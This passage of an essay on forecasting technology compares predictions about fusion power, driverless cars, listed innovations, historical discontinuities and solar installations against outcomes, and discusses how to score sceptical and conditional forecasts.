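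The American physicist Lyman Spitzer pointed out at the time that the results did not fit the theory. Less than four months later the Harwell team withdrew the claim, because the neutrons had come from instabilities in the plasma. One failed forecast at 90% does not prove bad judgement, since one in ten such forecasts should fail. But physicists already knew that electrical discharges could produce "false neutrons", and Time reported that Cockcroft's own colleague Peter Thonemann would not commit himself. The newspapers' forecast was even weaker, because neutrons from fusion would still not have shown that a machine could produce more energy than it used.

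### The triple product

Fusion researchers measure how close they are to that goal with the triple product, which is the fuel's density multiplied by its temperature and its confinement time. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel must be hot enough for them to collide at high speed and dense enough for them to collide often. It must also hold its heat, and confinement time measures how well it does so. If a plasma contains 10 megajoules of heat and loses 5 megajoules a second, its confinement time is two seconds.

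Physicists multiply density, temperature and confinement time because the product is roughly proportional to the ratio of fusion power to heat loss. At the temperatures a reactor needs, fusion power rises roughly with the square of the density and the square of the temperature. The rate of heat loss is proportional to density times temperature, divided by the confinement time. Dividing the power by the loss leaves density × temperature × confinement time.

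Wurzel and Hsu collected the published values in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025). Most of the machines below are tokamaks, ring-shaped devices of a Soviet design that replaced machines like ZETA. Temperatures are in thousands of electron volts (keV); 1 keV is about 12 million degrees.

| Year | Machine | Triple product (keV·s/m³) | Multiple of ZETA's |
|---|---|---|---|
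| 1957 | ZETA, Britain | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ | 1 |
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 22 |
| 1978 | Alcator A, United States | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 27,000 |
| 1984 | Alcator C, United States | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 130,000 |
| 1991 | JET, Britain | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 680,000 |
| 1995 | TFTR, United States | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 880,000 |
| 2039 (projected) | ITER, France | 7.4 × 10²¹ | 8,200,000 |

From 1957 to 1995 the record fusion triple product doubled about every two years, while sales of fusion electricity stayed at zero. A forecaster in 1975 would have done well for the next twenty years by assuming that the triple product would keep growing at that rate and that sales would stay at zero.

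The trend then stopped, and no tokamak has beaten TFTR's figure in more than thirty years. The next large step needs a much bigger machine, ITER. When ITER's partners signed their agreement in 2006, they planned to start the machine in 2016. A later schedule put the first experiments with its full fuel, a mixture of deuterium and tritium, in 2035, and a 2024 revision moved them to 2039. If ITER keeps to that date and performs as projected, the tokamak record will have risen about ninefold in 44 years, though ITER will not generate electricity.

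The triple product is also an imperfect guide to performance. Researchers can trade density against confinement time, but Wurzel and Hsu warn that they can't trade either for temperature. The American experiment MagLIF passed 10²¹, roughly the value at which a hot magnetic machine would break even, but its fuel reached only 2.6 keV and needed about 20. In 1997, JET achieved the highest energy gain of any tokamak without setting a triple-product record, because TFTR's record depended on unusually high temperatures.

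The measure also leaves out most of what a power station needs. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, call the underlying criterion only one of many equally important factors in commercial success. A 1976 US government plan listed 21 areas in which researchers had to succeed before anyone could build a demonstration reactor. Four were in physics, and the other 17 included materials, tritium processing, maintenance and cost. A forecaster who watched only the triple product would have missed those 17.

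### Energy gain, but no power station

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California uses 192 laser beams to crush a small capsule of fuel. Its managers planned to reach ignition, meaning more fusion energy than the laser delivers to the target, by 2012. They reached it on 5 December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser energy produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. Anyone who predicted each year that ignition would not happen that year was right for decades and then wrong in 2022.

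The gain has since grown from 1.5 to about 4.1, reached in an April 2025 shot that yielded 8.6 megajoules. The Russian news report *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026) credits part of the progress to a better capsule. The capsule's carbon shell contains some tungsten, which used to sit in a layer with sharp boundaries. These encouraged the shell to mix with the fuel. When the tungsten content changed gradually instead, shots produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the nearest comparable shot. The April 2025 yield was still the record when the report appeared in November 2026.

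These gains leave out the electricity that runs the lasers, roughly 300 megajoules a shot. A power plant would also have to fire 5 to 20 times a second, according to OKDiario's *California fires the world’s largest energy laser*, which relays NIF's figures. At ten shots a second, NIF's best result would give 86 megawatts of heat, while its lasers would draw about 3,000 megawatts of electricity. A commercial plant would need far more efficient lasers and a higher gain.

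Private companies are trying to close such gaps, and most were still building or testing in late 2026. Inertia Enterprises (2026), which wants to build a power plant using NIF's method, raised $450 million and licensed nearly 200 patents from NIF's laboratory. Pacific Fusion broke ground on a research campus in New Mexico in August, according to NNSA (2026), the US agency in charge of nuclear weapons. The company sees a credible chance of reaching high gain this decade, according to POWER Magazine's *Pacific Fusion Says Pulsed-Power Prototype Hits Milestone at National Lab* (2026). Wurzel and Hsu list 2027 as the projected date for results from SPARC, a compact tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts.

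According to MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026), the Canadian company General Fusion announced a "world first" in October, a plasma hotter than 1 keV. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor had reached 43 keV in 1995, so the result can be a first only for General Fusion's own method. It may be progress for that method, but it is little help in predicting when anyone will sell electricity.

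### Promises of driverless cars

Forecasts of driverless cars had shorter deadlines, and many came from people who controlled the budgets:

| Date | Who | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people will be able to use driverless cars within five years | Public trials with safety drivers began in 2017, and driverless rides in 2020 |
| August 2013 | Nissan | Self-driving cars on sale by 2020 | Nissan sold driver assistance that needs supervision |
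| August 2016 | Ford | Cars without steering wheels in ride services in 2021 | Ford's driverless venture closed in 2022 |
| November 2017 | General Motors | Driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022, and GM stopped funding them in 2024 |
| November 2017 | Philip Hammond, UK finance minister | Fully driverless cars on British roads by 2021 | Parliament passed the necessary law in 2024 |
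| March 2018 | Waymo | Enough cars for a million rides a day by about 2022 | Waymo averaged about 41,000 a day in 2025 |
| April 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in 2025, with an employee in each car |

All seven forecasts were wrong, but by very different margins. Brin's date was about three years too early. A sceptic who had replied in 2012 that driverless rides were thirty years away would have been much further off. Musk was wrong about both the date and the number of cars.

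Rare situations caused much of the delay in driverless cars. A car can learn to handle ordinary traffic fairly quickly, but it also has to cope with a mattress on the motorway or a police officer waving it through a red light. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd event, each happening once in 100 million miles. A car will then meet one of them about every 10,000 miles, although its engineers have seen hardly any examples of each kind.

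Ari Allyn-Feuer gave this reason in 2016 when he predicted that Level 4 cars would be neither on the market nor close to it by 2021. A Level 4 car drives without a human ready to take over, but only in certain areas or conditions. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) counts this prediction as a success. He was right about the carmakers that had promised otherwise, but Waymo had been selling Level 4 rides in the suburbs of Phoenix since October 2020. Rare situations had only delayed the technology and kept it local.

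Proving that a driverless car is safe takes even longer than making it safe. In the 2010s, American traffic killed about one person for every 90 million miles driven. A driverless fleet exactly that dangerous would still have about a 5% chance of driving 270 million miles without a death, so a company would need at least that many miles without one to rule out that level of danger with 95% confidence from deaths alone. Waymo's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in California in 2018. At that rate, the test would have taken about two centuries. Companies could learn faster from minor collisions and simulations, but regulators and the public then had to accept them as predictors of deaths. Waymo's whole service now drives enough to make counting deaths practical. Its cars covered 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

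Cost was another obstacle. Each car carries expensive sensors, and people still have to help it remotely. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculated from the state regulator's data that Waymo's staff helped about four times per 100 rides that quarter. Nearly 48% of the miles had no passenger. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that Alphabet's division for Waymo and other ventures lost $2.05 billion in the quarter on revenue of $372 million. These figures don't separate out Waymo's own loss, but they don't show that driverless taxis make money yet either.

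Customers are nevertheless buying the rides. Waymo sold about 50,000 rides a week in May 2024 and more than 400,000 a week by February 2026. It provided 15 million in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024. By October 2026 it operated in 15 American cities. In California it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, up 50% on a year earlier.

Growth has not been smooth. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026, and its California rides fell 3% from the second quarter to the third. A forecaster who saw rides triple in 2025 and expected them to triple everywhere again in 2026 would have been too optimistic about California. Collisions, counting any contact however slight, fell to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the regulator has published comparable data.

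### Scoring "not this year"

A sceptic who predicted every January from 1956 that nobody would sell fusion electricity in the next twelve months would have been right all 70 times by the end of 2025. A yearly forecast from 2013 that no company would start selling rides to the public in cars with nobody at the wheel would have been right seven times, then wrong in 2020.

Seven out of eight is still a good record, but if the sceptic gave a probability of zero each time, a forecaster who said 12.5% every year would have a better Brier score. The sceptic's squared errors would add up to 1, all of it from 2020, and the other forecaster's to 0.875. Any constant probability between zero and 25% would beat the sceptic. In general, after n years without the event and one year with it, a constant probability above zero beats zero if it is below 2/(n + 1). For fusion electricity arriving in the 71st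 year, the limit would be about 2.8%. The fusion sceptic's long record is therefore hard to beat on this measure, even if the next forecast is wrong, although the logarithmic score would give an infinite penalty for that one miss.

The sceptic about driverless cars made the same forecast every year, so in 2019 that forecast gave no warning of a change. Laplace's rule would have made the forecast worse, because the chance it gives for each new year, counting from 2013, kept falling and reached 11% in 2020.

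Forecasters had better evidence than company promises. In California, Waymo's test cars averaged about 1,200 miles between safety-driver takeovers in 2015 and about 11,000 in 2018. In November 2017 the company said it was testing cars on public roads in Arizona with the driver's seat empty, and in December 2018 it began selling rides with safety drivers. This evidence couldn't establish the exact year, but it gave forecasters good reason to go well above 11%. Removing the safety driver was stronger evidence than a promise, because a company that does so too early risks killing someone and losing its business. Ford and General Motors had announced dates without taking that step.

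A similar sign for fusion would be a machine that sends more electricity to the grid than it takes, runs for weeks, and makes its own tritium. No machine has done any of these, which is a much better reason to expect no commercial fusion electricity in 2027 than the sceptic's 70 correct answers.

The US government's audit office (GAO 1979) told Congress not to look to fusion to solve the country's near-term or mid-term energy problems, but accepted that continued research was needed to keep the option open. It based this sceptical forecast on a review of the obstacles, not on the rule, and didn't imply that fusion would never work.

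### When missing money is a fair excuse

Supporters of fusion often reply that the forecasts failed because governments never paid for the work. Their best evidence is the 1976 plan, ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), by the US energy research agency. It set out five levels of effort, which it called Logics, and the date when each might produce a demonstration reactor:

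| Level of effort | Demonstration reactor |
|---|---|
| I. Basic research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never |
| II. Moderate growth | Early 21st century |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 |
| IV. Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s |
| V. Maximum effective effort | About 1990 |

Logic III would have cost about $15.5 billion in 1978 dollars, with annual spending rising from $304 million in 1977 to $755 million in 1982. *Two Historic Fusion Documents Published* (2001), a notice written when the plan finally appeared in a journal, says that neither the required funding nor the large intermediate machines followed. By 1985 the government had dropped the goal of a working reactor by 2000, because securing energy supplies seemed less urgent.

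Underfunding is a fair excuse for this plan, because its planners made the forecast conditional on funding beforehand, gave a dollar figure for each year, and said that low funding might mean no reactor at all. The funding condition for 1998 was not met, so the absence of a reactor that year does not refute the forecast. It does not support the forecast either, because a sceptic who thought fusion would fail however much was spent would also have expected no reactor in 1998.

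The parts of the plan that Congress did fund are a better test. TFTR was due to start in mid-1981 and first ran in December 1982. Its designers had aimed to break even, but at best it produced a little over a quarter as much fusion power as the heating power put in. NIF was also built, and it reached ignition ten years late. These results are a reason to expect that Logic III's later steps would have slipped too, though they don't show that it would have failed.

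Funding also depends partly on progress. Logic III assumed that spending would grow if "adequate progress is evident", so disappointing results could have stopped the funding even in a country that badly needed energy. Someone who blames the funding has to show that it fell for other reasons. The easing of the energy crisis is one such reason and probably explains part of the shortfall.

Even a sound conditional forecast does not tell a government what to expect unless the government also knows how likely the condition is. Suppose a planner in 1976 gave a reactor by 1998 an 80% chance with full funding and a 5% chance without it, and thought full funding had a 20% chance (all invented figures). The overall chance was then 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%. Reporting only the 80% would not have told most readers what they wanted to know, which was how likely a reactor was overall. Bhabha gave no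 condition, so his supporters cannot add one afterwards.

Driverless-car companies sometimes blame delays on a lack of legal permission. But Arizona's governor invited testing in 2015 and the state imposed few restrictions, yet no company sold driverless rides there until 2020, so a lack of permission cannot explain those years. It does explain some later delays, such as Waymo's wait until August 2026 for California's approval to expand to Sacramento and San Diego. California suspended Cruise's permit in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian who had been hit by another vehicle. Cruise lost permission because of how its car behaved and how the company reported the crash, so the loss is evidence about the product. Hammond had less reason than the companies to blame a lack of permission, because his own government was responsible for proposing the law he needed.

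A conditional forecast cannot be proved wrong if its condition has no limit. If the forecast is that fusion will work "with enough money", any failure can be blamed on too little money. The forecaster can avoid this by naming an amount, a date and an intermediate result that should appear even with partial funding. A contract can also make a forecast testable. In 2023 the American company Helion agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028, and accepted financial penalties if it fails to deliver.

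## Two counts: how often forecast technologies arrived and how often progress jumped

Flight, the atomic bomb, fusion and driverless cars are well known partly because some forecasts about them went badly wrong. Defenders of bold forecasts can cite Szilard, and critics can cite Bhabha. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* criticizes most arguments about long-range forecasting for consisting of such examples. These examples can't show how often either side is wrong.

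A fair count has to include both the forecasts that came true and those that didn't. Some researchers have checked how many of the technologies on old lists of predictions arrived. Others have checked how often measures of technical progress, such as the heights of buildings, jumped ahead of their trend.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who co-founded the Hudson Institute, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener in 1967. The book lists 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" in the last third of the century.

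Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight people with experience in a range of scientific fields grade each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good one that had come true, a 3 something that might still happen, a 4 a mistake, and a 5 a baffling mistake. A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower. A forecast could therefore fall short even if most of the panel thought it had come true. For example, six grades of 2 and two of 4 average 2.5.

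About 45% of the forecasts passed. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), the judges gave some of their best grades to cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. They gave some of their worst to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence.

About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with half or fewer in each of the other eight fields. Albright's explanation is that by 1967 the underlying technologies had been getting steadily better and cheaper, so assuming that those trends would continue gave good forecasts. Human hibernation, another of the forecast technologies, had no comparable trend.

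The economist John Kay argues in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that someone who extended trends in 1966 would have expected far more change than occurred in materials, transport, drugs and ways of living, and too little only in electronics. Albright's advice to look for sustained trends is therefore useful only if forecasters also ask what keeps each trend going. Albright names one cause in computing, which is that falling costs let more people experiment and contribute improvements.

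Muehlhauser concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They wrote, ambiguously, that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. But they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations on which they would accept "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". That means odds of at most five to one, or a probability of 83%, so they must have thought each of the hundred main forecasts more likely than that.

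A sceptic who gave each of the hundred innovations a 5% chance would have done almost as badly as someone who gave each a 92% chance, with a Brier score of 0.41 compared with about 0.47. Giving each a 50% chance would have scored 0.25. A 5% prior may be reasonable for a proposal picked at random, but Kahn and Wiener had picked the innovations they thought most likely, and nearly half arrived.

### Other lists, and what counts as a hit

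Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and could establish the outcome of 435. Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period before or after the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

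By this rule, 47 of the 128 technology forecasts (37%) succeeded. The share was 41% for population forecasts and 18% for economic ones, so technology wasn't unusually hard to predict. Mullins also checked 32 technology and population forecasts from *The Year 2000*, and 12 succeeded.

The rule counts an event that happens too early as a failure, so the 63% of technology forecasts that failed include some for technologies that did arrive. The rule also allows larger errors in longer forecasts, so a 30-year forecast that is off by nine years counts as a success. Mullins found similar success rates for ten-year forecasts (34%) and forecasts of more than 20 years (36%), but this doesn't show that the longer forecasts were equally precise.

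Mullins also reports that long-term forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. But this comparison requires an arrival date, so it leaves out forecasts of technologies that still haven't arrived, which are the ones that were most clearly too optimistic.

Forecasts that extended measured trends succeeded 48% of the time, while those based on expert opinion succeeded 16% of the time. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by the think tank RAND, so the gap may reflect flaws in that report more than the ability of experts in general. It predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although they had been using the bazooka since 1942. An earlier analysis, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen,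 and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions of change that Americans made in those years with their predictions that the status quo would continue. Fewer than half of all the predictions had come true or were coming true, and predictions of continuity were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change. This does not refute the status-quo prior, because people rarely predict that something will stay the same unless others expect it to change. Newcomb, for example, wrote about aeroplanes because inventors were trying to build them. Wise's sample therefore leaves out most of the cases in which nothing changed and nobody had expected it to.

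The forecasting group Arb Research scored predictions by three science-fiction writers, using only their non-fiction. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, explains that he commissioned the study and chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because people remember them for their stories, not for being right. The researchers searched about a third of the writers' non-fiction and graded each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. Most had no clear date, so the researchers usually filled in the average period from the same author's dated predictions. The results for predictions about what technology could do, at least 30 years ahead, were:

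| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct, without ambiguous cases | Share correct, counting ambiguous cases as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 | 4 | 8 | 73% | 48% |
| Clarke | 85 | 82 | 29 | 51% | 43% |
| Heinlein | 14 | 20 | 6 | 41% | 35% |

Arb also rated how far each prediction departed from what people already expected. Excluding ambiguous cases, Asimov got 10 of 21 difficult predictions right, Clarke got 14 of 24, and Heinlein got 1 of 17.

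These shares don't measure how often predicted technologies arrived, because some correct predictions were that something would not happen. Asimov wrote in 1964 that only unpiloted ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, and Heinlein got credit for ruling out time travel. The grading is also open to dispute. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years, and Yuri Gagarin orbited the earth in 1961. Arb marked the prediction as incorrect, and a commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's essay objected.

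The same predictions can look accurate or inaccurate depending on how they are scored. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions were right. When Dan Luu checked a Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's supporters had cited for that figure, he found 7%. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti scored more generously in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, giving forecasts made in the 1990s about 2020 an average accuracy of 0.76. They report that 89% of the forecasts named directions of research that had produced something or still looked promising. A forecast can meet that standard even if nobody ever builds the technology it describes. Like Albright, they found forecasts about information technology more accurate than those about physical technology.

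### Measuring a jump in years

Once a technology exists, forecasters can ask how often its progress departs from the earlier trend. AI Impacts gives the example of a technology that had been improving by two units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. It now stands at 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so it is a 95-year discontinuity.

The size of the discontinuity depends on how the forecaster describes the old rate. If growth had instead been exponential, at a third of a per cent a year, going from 600 to 800 would have taken about 86 years, and the discontinuity would be 81 years.

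AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from cotton gins to particle accelerators. It found at least one jump of more than ten years in 20 trends, and at least one of more than a century in 15. Some of these trends were so irregular that the jump might have been part of the usual variation. The researchers therefore judged which jumps clearly departed from the earlier trend, and called those robust. Ten events caused a robust jump of more than a century:

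| Year | Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| 1858 | The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
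| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German long-range gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per unit weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
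| 1987 | The ceramic superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Jumps are overrepresented in this sample because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them and offered a reward for suggestions. About 32% of the trends had a robust jump of more than a century's worth of progress, and AI Impacts treats that share as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

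Even with that bias, the average trend had only about one such jump per thousand years, which would give a 2% chance over 20 years. But many of the records cover long periods with few measurements, and about 1.4% of new data points were robust jumps of more than a century. If a technology had a new data point every year, and each had a 1.4% chance of being such a jump, the chance over 20 years would be about 25%. That is probably too high, since less can change between yearly measurements than between measurements decades apart. The same survey can therefore give very different priors, depending on whether a forecaster counts years or data points.

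Nuño Sempere tried to avoid selecting for jumps. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, he looked at 50 technologies that he expected to be roughly a random sample, and judged more loosely whether each had shown a big discontinuity. He found that between 4 and 12 of them had (8% to 24%). For a technology that shows a discontinuity at some point, he put the chance of one at about 1% a year. Together, these figures imply a chance of roughly 1.5% to 4.5% over 20 years if the forecaster knows nothing else about the technology. Converted to a yearly rate, this is close to the AI Impacts estimate, but both rest on rough judgements.

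### How a different curve removes a jump

The number of jumps counted can depend heavily on the growth curve assumed. AI Impacts studied the largest warships of the British Royal Navy from 1637 to 1876. It found eleven jumps of more than ten years' progress in tonnage, a measure of capacity, and six in weight when it assumed linear or exponential growth, but none when it assumed hyperbolic growth.

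In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose ship size doubles in 50 years, then in 25, then in 12.5. After the second doubling, someone who assumes exponential growth expects the next to take another 25 years. The third doubling comes 12.5 years early and counts as a discontinuity, although a forecaster who fitted a hyperbola would have predicted it exactly.

The hyperbola also predicts that size will become infinite on a particular date, which for the warships was in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was about 400 years ahead of the linear or exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbola. Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the ship could hardly have been further ahead of a curve that was about to reach infinity. By many measures, nobody built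 a larger ship for another forty years, so a hyperbolic forecast would have been fairly accurate about the ship's arrival but badly wrong about the decades that followed.

The choice of measure can also affect the size of the jump. Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* compared ships by length and found a jump of only about 40 years, because the *Great Eastern* was not quite twice as long as its predecessors. But if ships keep the same proportions and grow exponentially, length and weight give the same number of years, because weight rises with the cube of length in both the trend and the jump. Some of the difference from AI Impacts' result may therefore come from the ships compared. AI Impacts had no complete record of the world's largest ships and used warships, while Sempere used passenger and sailing ships.

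The first transatlantic telegraph was a jump only for short messages. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for anything over about 1,400 words. AI Impacts multiplied the amount of information that telecommunications could carry by the distance, and found no jump of more than ten years' progress in this measure between 1840 and 2015.

Changing the period can also create or remove a jump. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structures ever built, since people had barely exceeded the height of the pyramids in four thousand years. Compared only with structures standing at the time, it was 54 years ahead. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in land speed records when it fitted one straight line to all the records, but four when it fitted a separate line to each of several shorter periods.

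Jumps were most common in measures of a single feature of a product, such as height or size, where 13 of 16 trends had one. Among measures of how well a product did its main job, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day, only 2 of 6 had one. Engineers can push one feature far ahead by giving up others. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, but they carried little explosive and could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. The huge ship *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years, so someone who had doubted that a ship that large would be useful would have been right.

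### Predictable jumps and changes of pace

Some jumps were predictable from another trend. Aeroplanes gradually flew faster and further, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By 1919 they were about four times as fast as the best liners, so the record jumped on the first successful crossing. Crossing times alone would have shown steady progress by ships, but a forecaster who also tracked the range of aeroplanes could have expected a jump, even without knowing the exact year.

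Intercontinental missiles are a clearer case. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so to cross the Atlantic it has to start at about 7,000 knots, far faster than any aeroplane of the 1950s. Rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes, and Grace argues that anyone following both trends could have predicted the jump in speed.

Progress can also speed up greatly without producing a jump. Suppose a machine has been improving by one unit a year and starts improving by ten. The first yearly measurement shows ten years of progress at the old rate, a discontinuity of nine years, which is too small for AI Impacts to count. But this is a structural break, so the gap from the old trend keeps growing, and after ten years the machine is 90 units ahead.

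Several of AI Impacts' jumps came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. The highest known temperature for superconductivity had been rising by about 0.4 degrees a year, and after the 1987 discovery it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before printing and every 43 years shortly after it. Counting only jumps therefore understates how often a trend stops being a good guide.

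### DeepMind's use of the survey

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite AI Impacts' survey as evidence that large jumps are rare in technology, though they accept that a paradigm shift could cause one. They assume in their safety plan that AI's general abilities won't leap ahead while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. If they are right, developers can test safety methods on each generation of systems before they build a much more capable one.

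Because of how AI Impacts chose its trends, jumps are probably even rarer in other technologies, which strengthens this argument. But the survey measures progress against time, while Shah and colleagues assume continuity relative to inputs. Abilities could grow smoothly with computing power and still jump from one year to the next if computing power jumped. The survey can't test for this, because AI Impacts did not measure what people spent to set each record.

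The caveat about paradigm shifts also matters, since nuclear weapons and the 1987 superconductor both depended on recent discoveries in basic science. But most such discoveries don't cause jumps that AI Impacts could detect. Grace guesses from a list of major discoveries that the twentieth century had about 70 of comparable importance, which gives a rate of 2 in 70. That rate is too low for discoveries that immediately give people a new ability, because many of the 70, such as those about pulsars, didn't. But penicillin, which was also on the list, did, and AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in the decline of American deaths from syphilis.

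## Solar power: forecasts that held the level and forecasts that followed the trend

Even gradual progress can surprise forecasters. Solar panels got cheaper for decades without any single major advance, and the world now installs about eight times as much solar capacity each year as it did in 2016. During most of that growth, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, showed yearly installations staying roughly level in its central projections. People who extrapolated the trend in costs made better forecasts, although the same method would have failed badly for some other technologies.

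### Projections that stayed level

The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra plots the solar projection from each edition of the IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook* against actual installations. Koomey writes in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that Hoekstra's chart shows the agency raising its starting point each year to match the latest figures, then projecting that installations would stay at that level.

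The projections below come from Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* (2024), pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*, and *Predicting Solar*, a November 2026 post by the pseudonymous blogger Cremieux. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, about the capacity of a large nuclear reactor, but solar panels reach full output only in strong sunlight.

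| Year of projection | Projected yearly installations | Actual yearly installations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 50 GW, levelling out and then declining from 2017 | About 75 GW in 2016, 553 GW in 2024 |
| 2018 | A steady decline to 90 GW by 2035 | About 135 GW in 2020, 605 GW in 2025 |
| 2025 | An average of 540 to 650 GW up to 2035, depending on the scenario | 605 GW in 2025 |
| 2026 | About 600 GW up to 2040 | Probably 515 to 550 GW in 2026 |

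The figure for 2024 is from PV Tech's *World adds 553GW of solar capacity in 2024 as energy demand grows*. The 605 GW for 2025 is the IEA's own count, as reported in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). Other counts for that year are higher. Cremieux uses 634 GW, and pv magazine's *Global solar additions hit 690 GW in 2025* (2026) reports about 690 GW from an IEA research programme on solar power.

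The IEA's projections assumed that yearly solar installations would stay at their current level, so total capacity would grow steadily. The projections were too low because installations grew by a large percentage in most years.

Commercial forecasters made similar mistakes. According to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie projected in 2019 that installations would peak at 120 to 125 GW a year through 2024. Actual installations in 2024 were more than four times as high. The research firm BloombergNEF forecast in 2019 that global installations would be 124 to 157 GW in 2021, and later raised its range to 160 to 209 GW.

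### The agency's reply

The IEA says its critics misread the *Outlook*, which presents several scenarios, "none of which is a forecast" (IEA, *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, 2025). The Current Policies Scenario covers only laws and regulations already in place, while the Stated Policies Scenario adds measures that governments have announced but not yet carried out. A third scenario starts from the goal of net zero emissions by 2050 and describes a path to it.

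This defence is reasonable up to a point. As with the 1976 fusion plan, a projection that assumes certain policies is not refuted if governments adopt others. The flat lines can also have a stated cause. According to pv magazine, installations under current policies in the 2025 edition stall near their 2024 level largely because electricity grids struggle to absorb more solar power.

Even the IEA's most progressive scenarios vastly underestimated solar power, according to pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025), which describes a review of the editions since 1993. Those scenarios assumed ambitious policies, so missing policies cannot fully explain the errors. The agency must also have been wrong about something else, such as how quickly panels would get cheaper or how many people would buy them at the lower price.

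The IEA does publish forecasts, in a separate series of reports on renewable energy. In October 2025 it forecast nearly 600 GW of new solar capacity for that year, then slightly lower installations from 2026 to 2028 because of slowdowns in China and the United States, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). The 2025 figure was accurate by the agency's own count, and the forecast of lower installations looks right so far. Its latest forecast is for 3,600 GW between 2026 and 2031, according to Touriño Jacobo's *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (2026). That is about 600 GW a year if it covers six full years.

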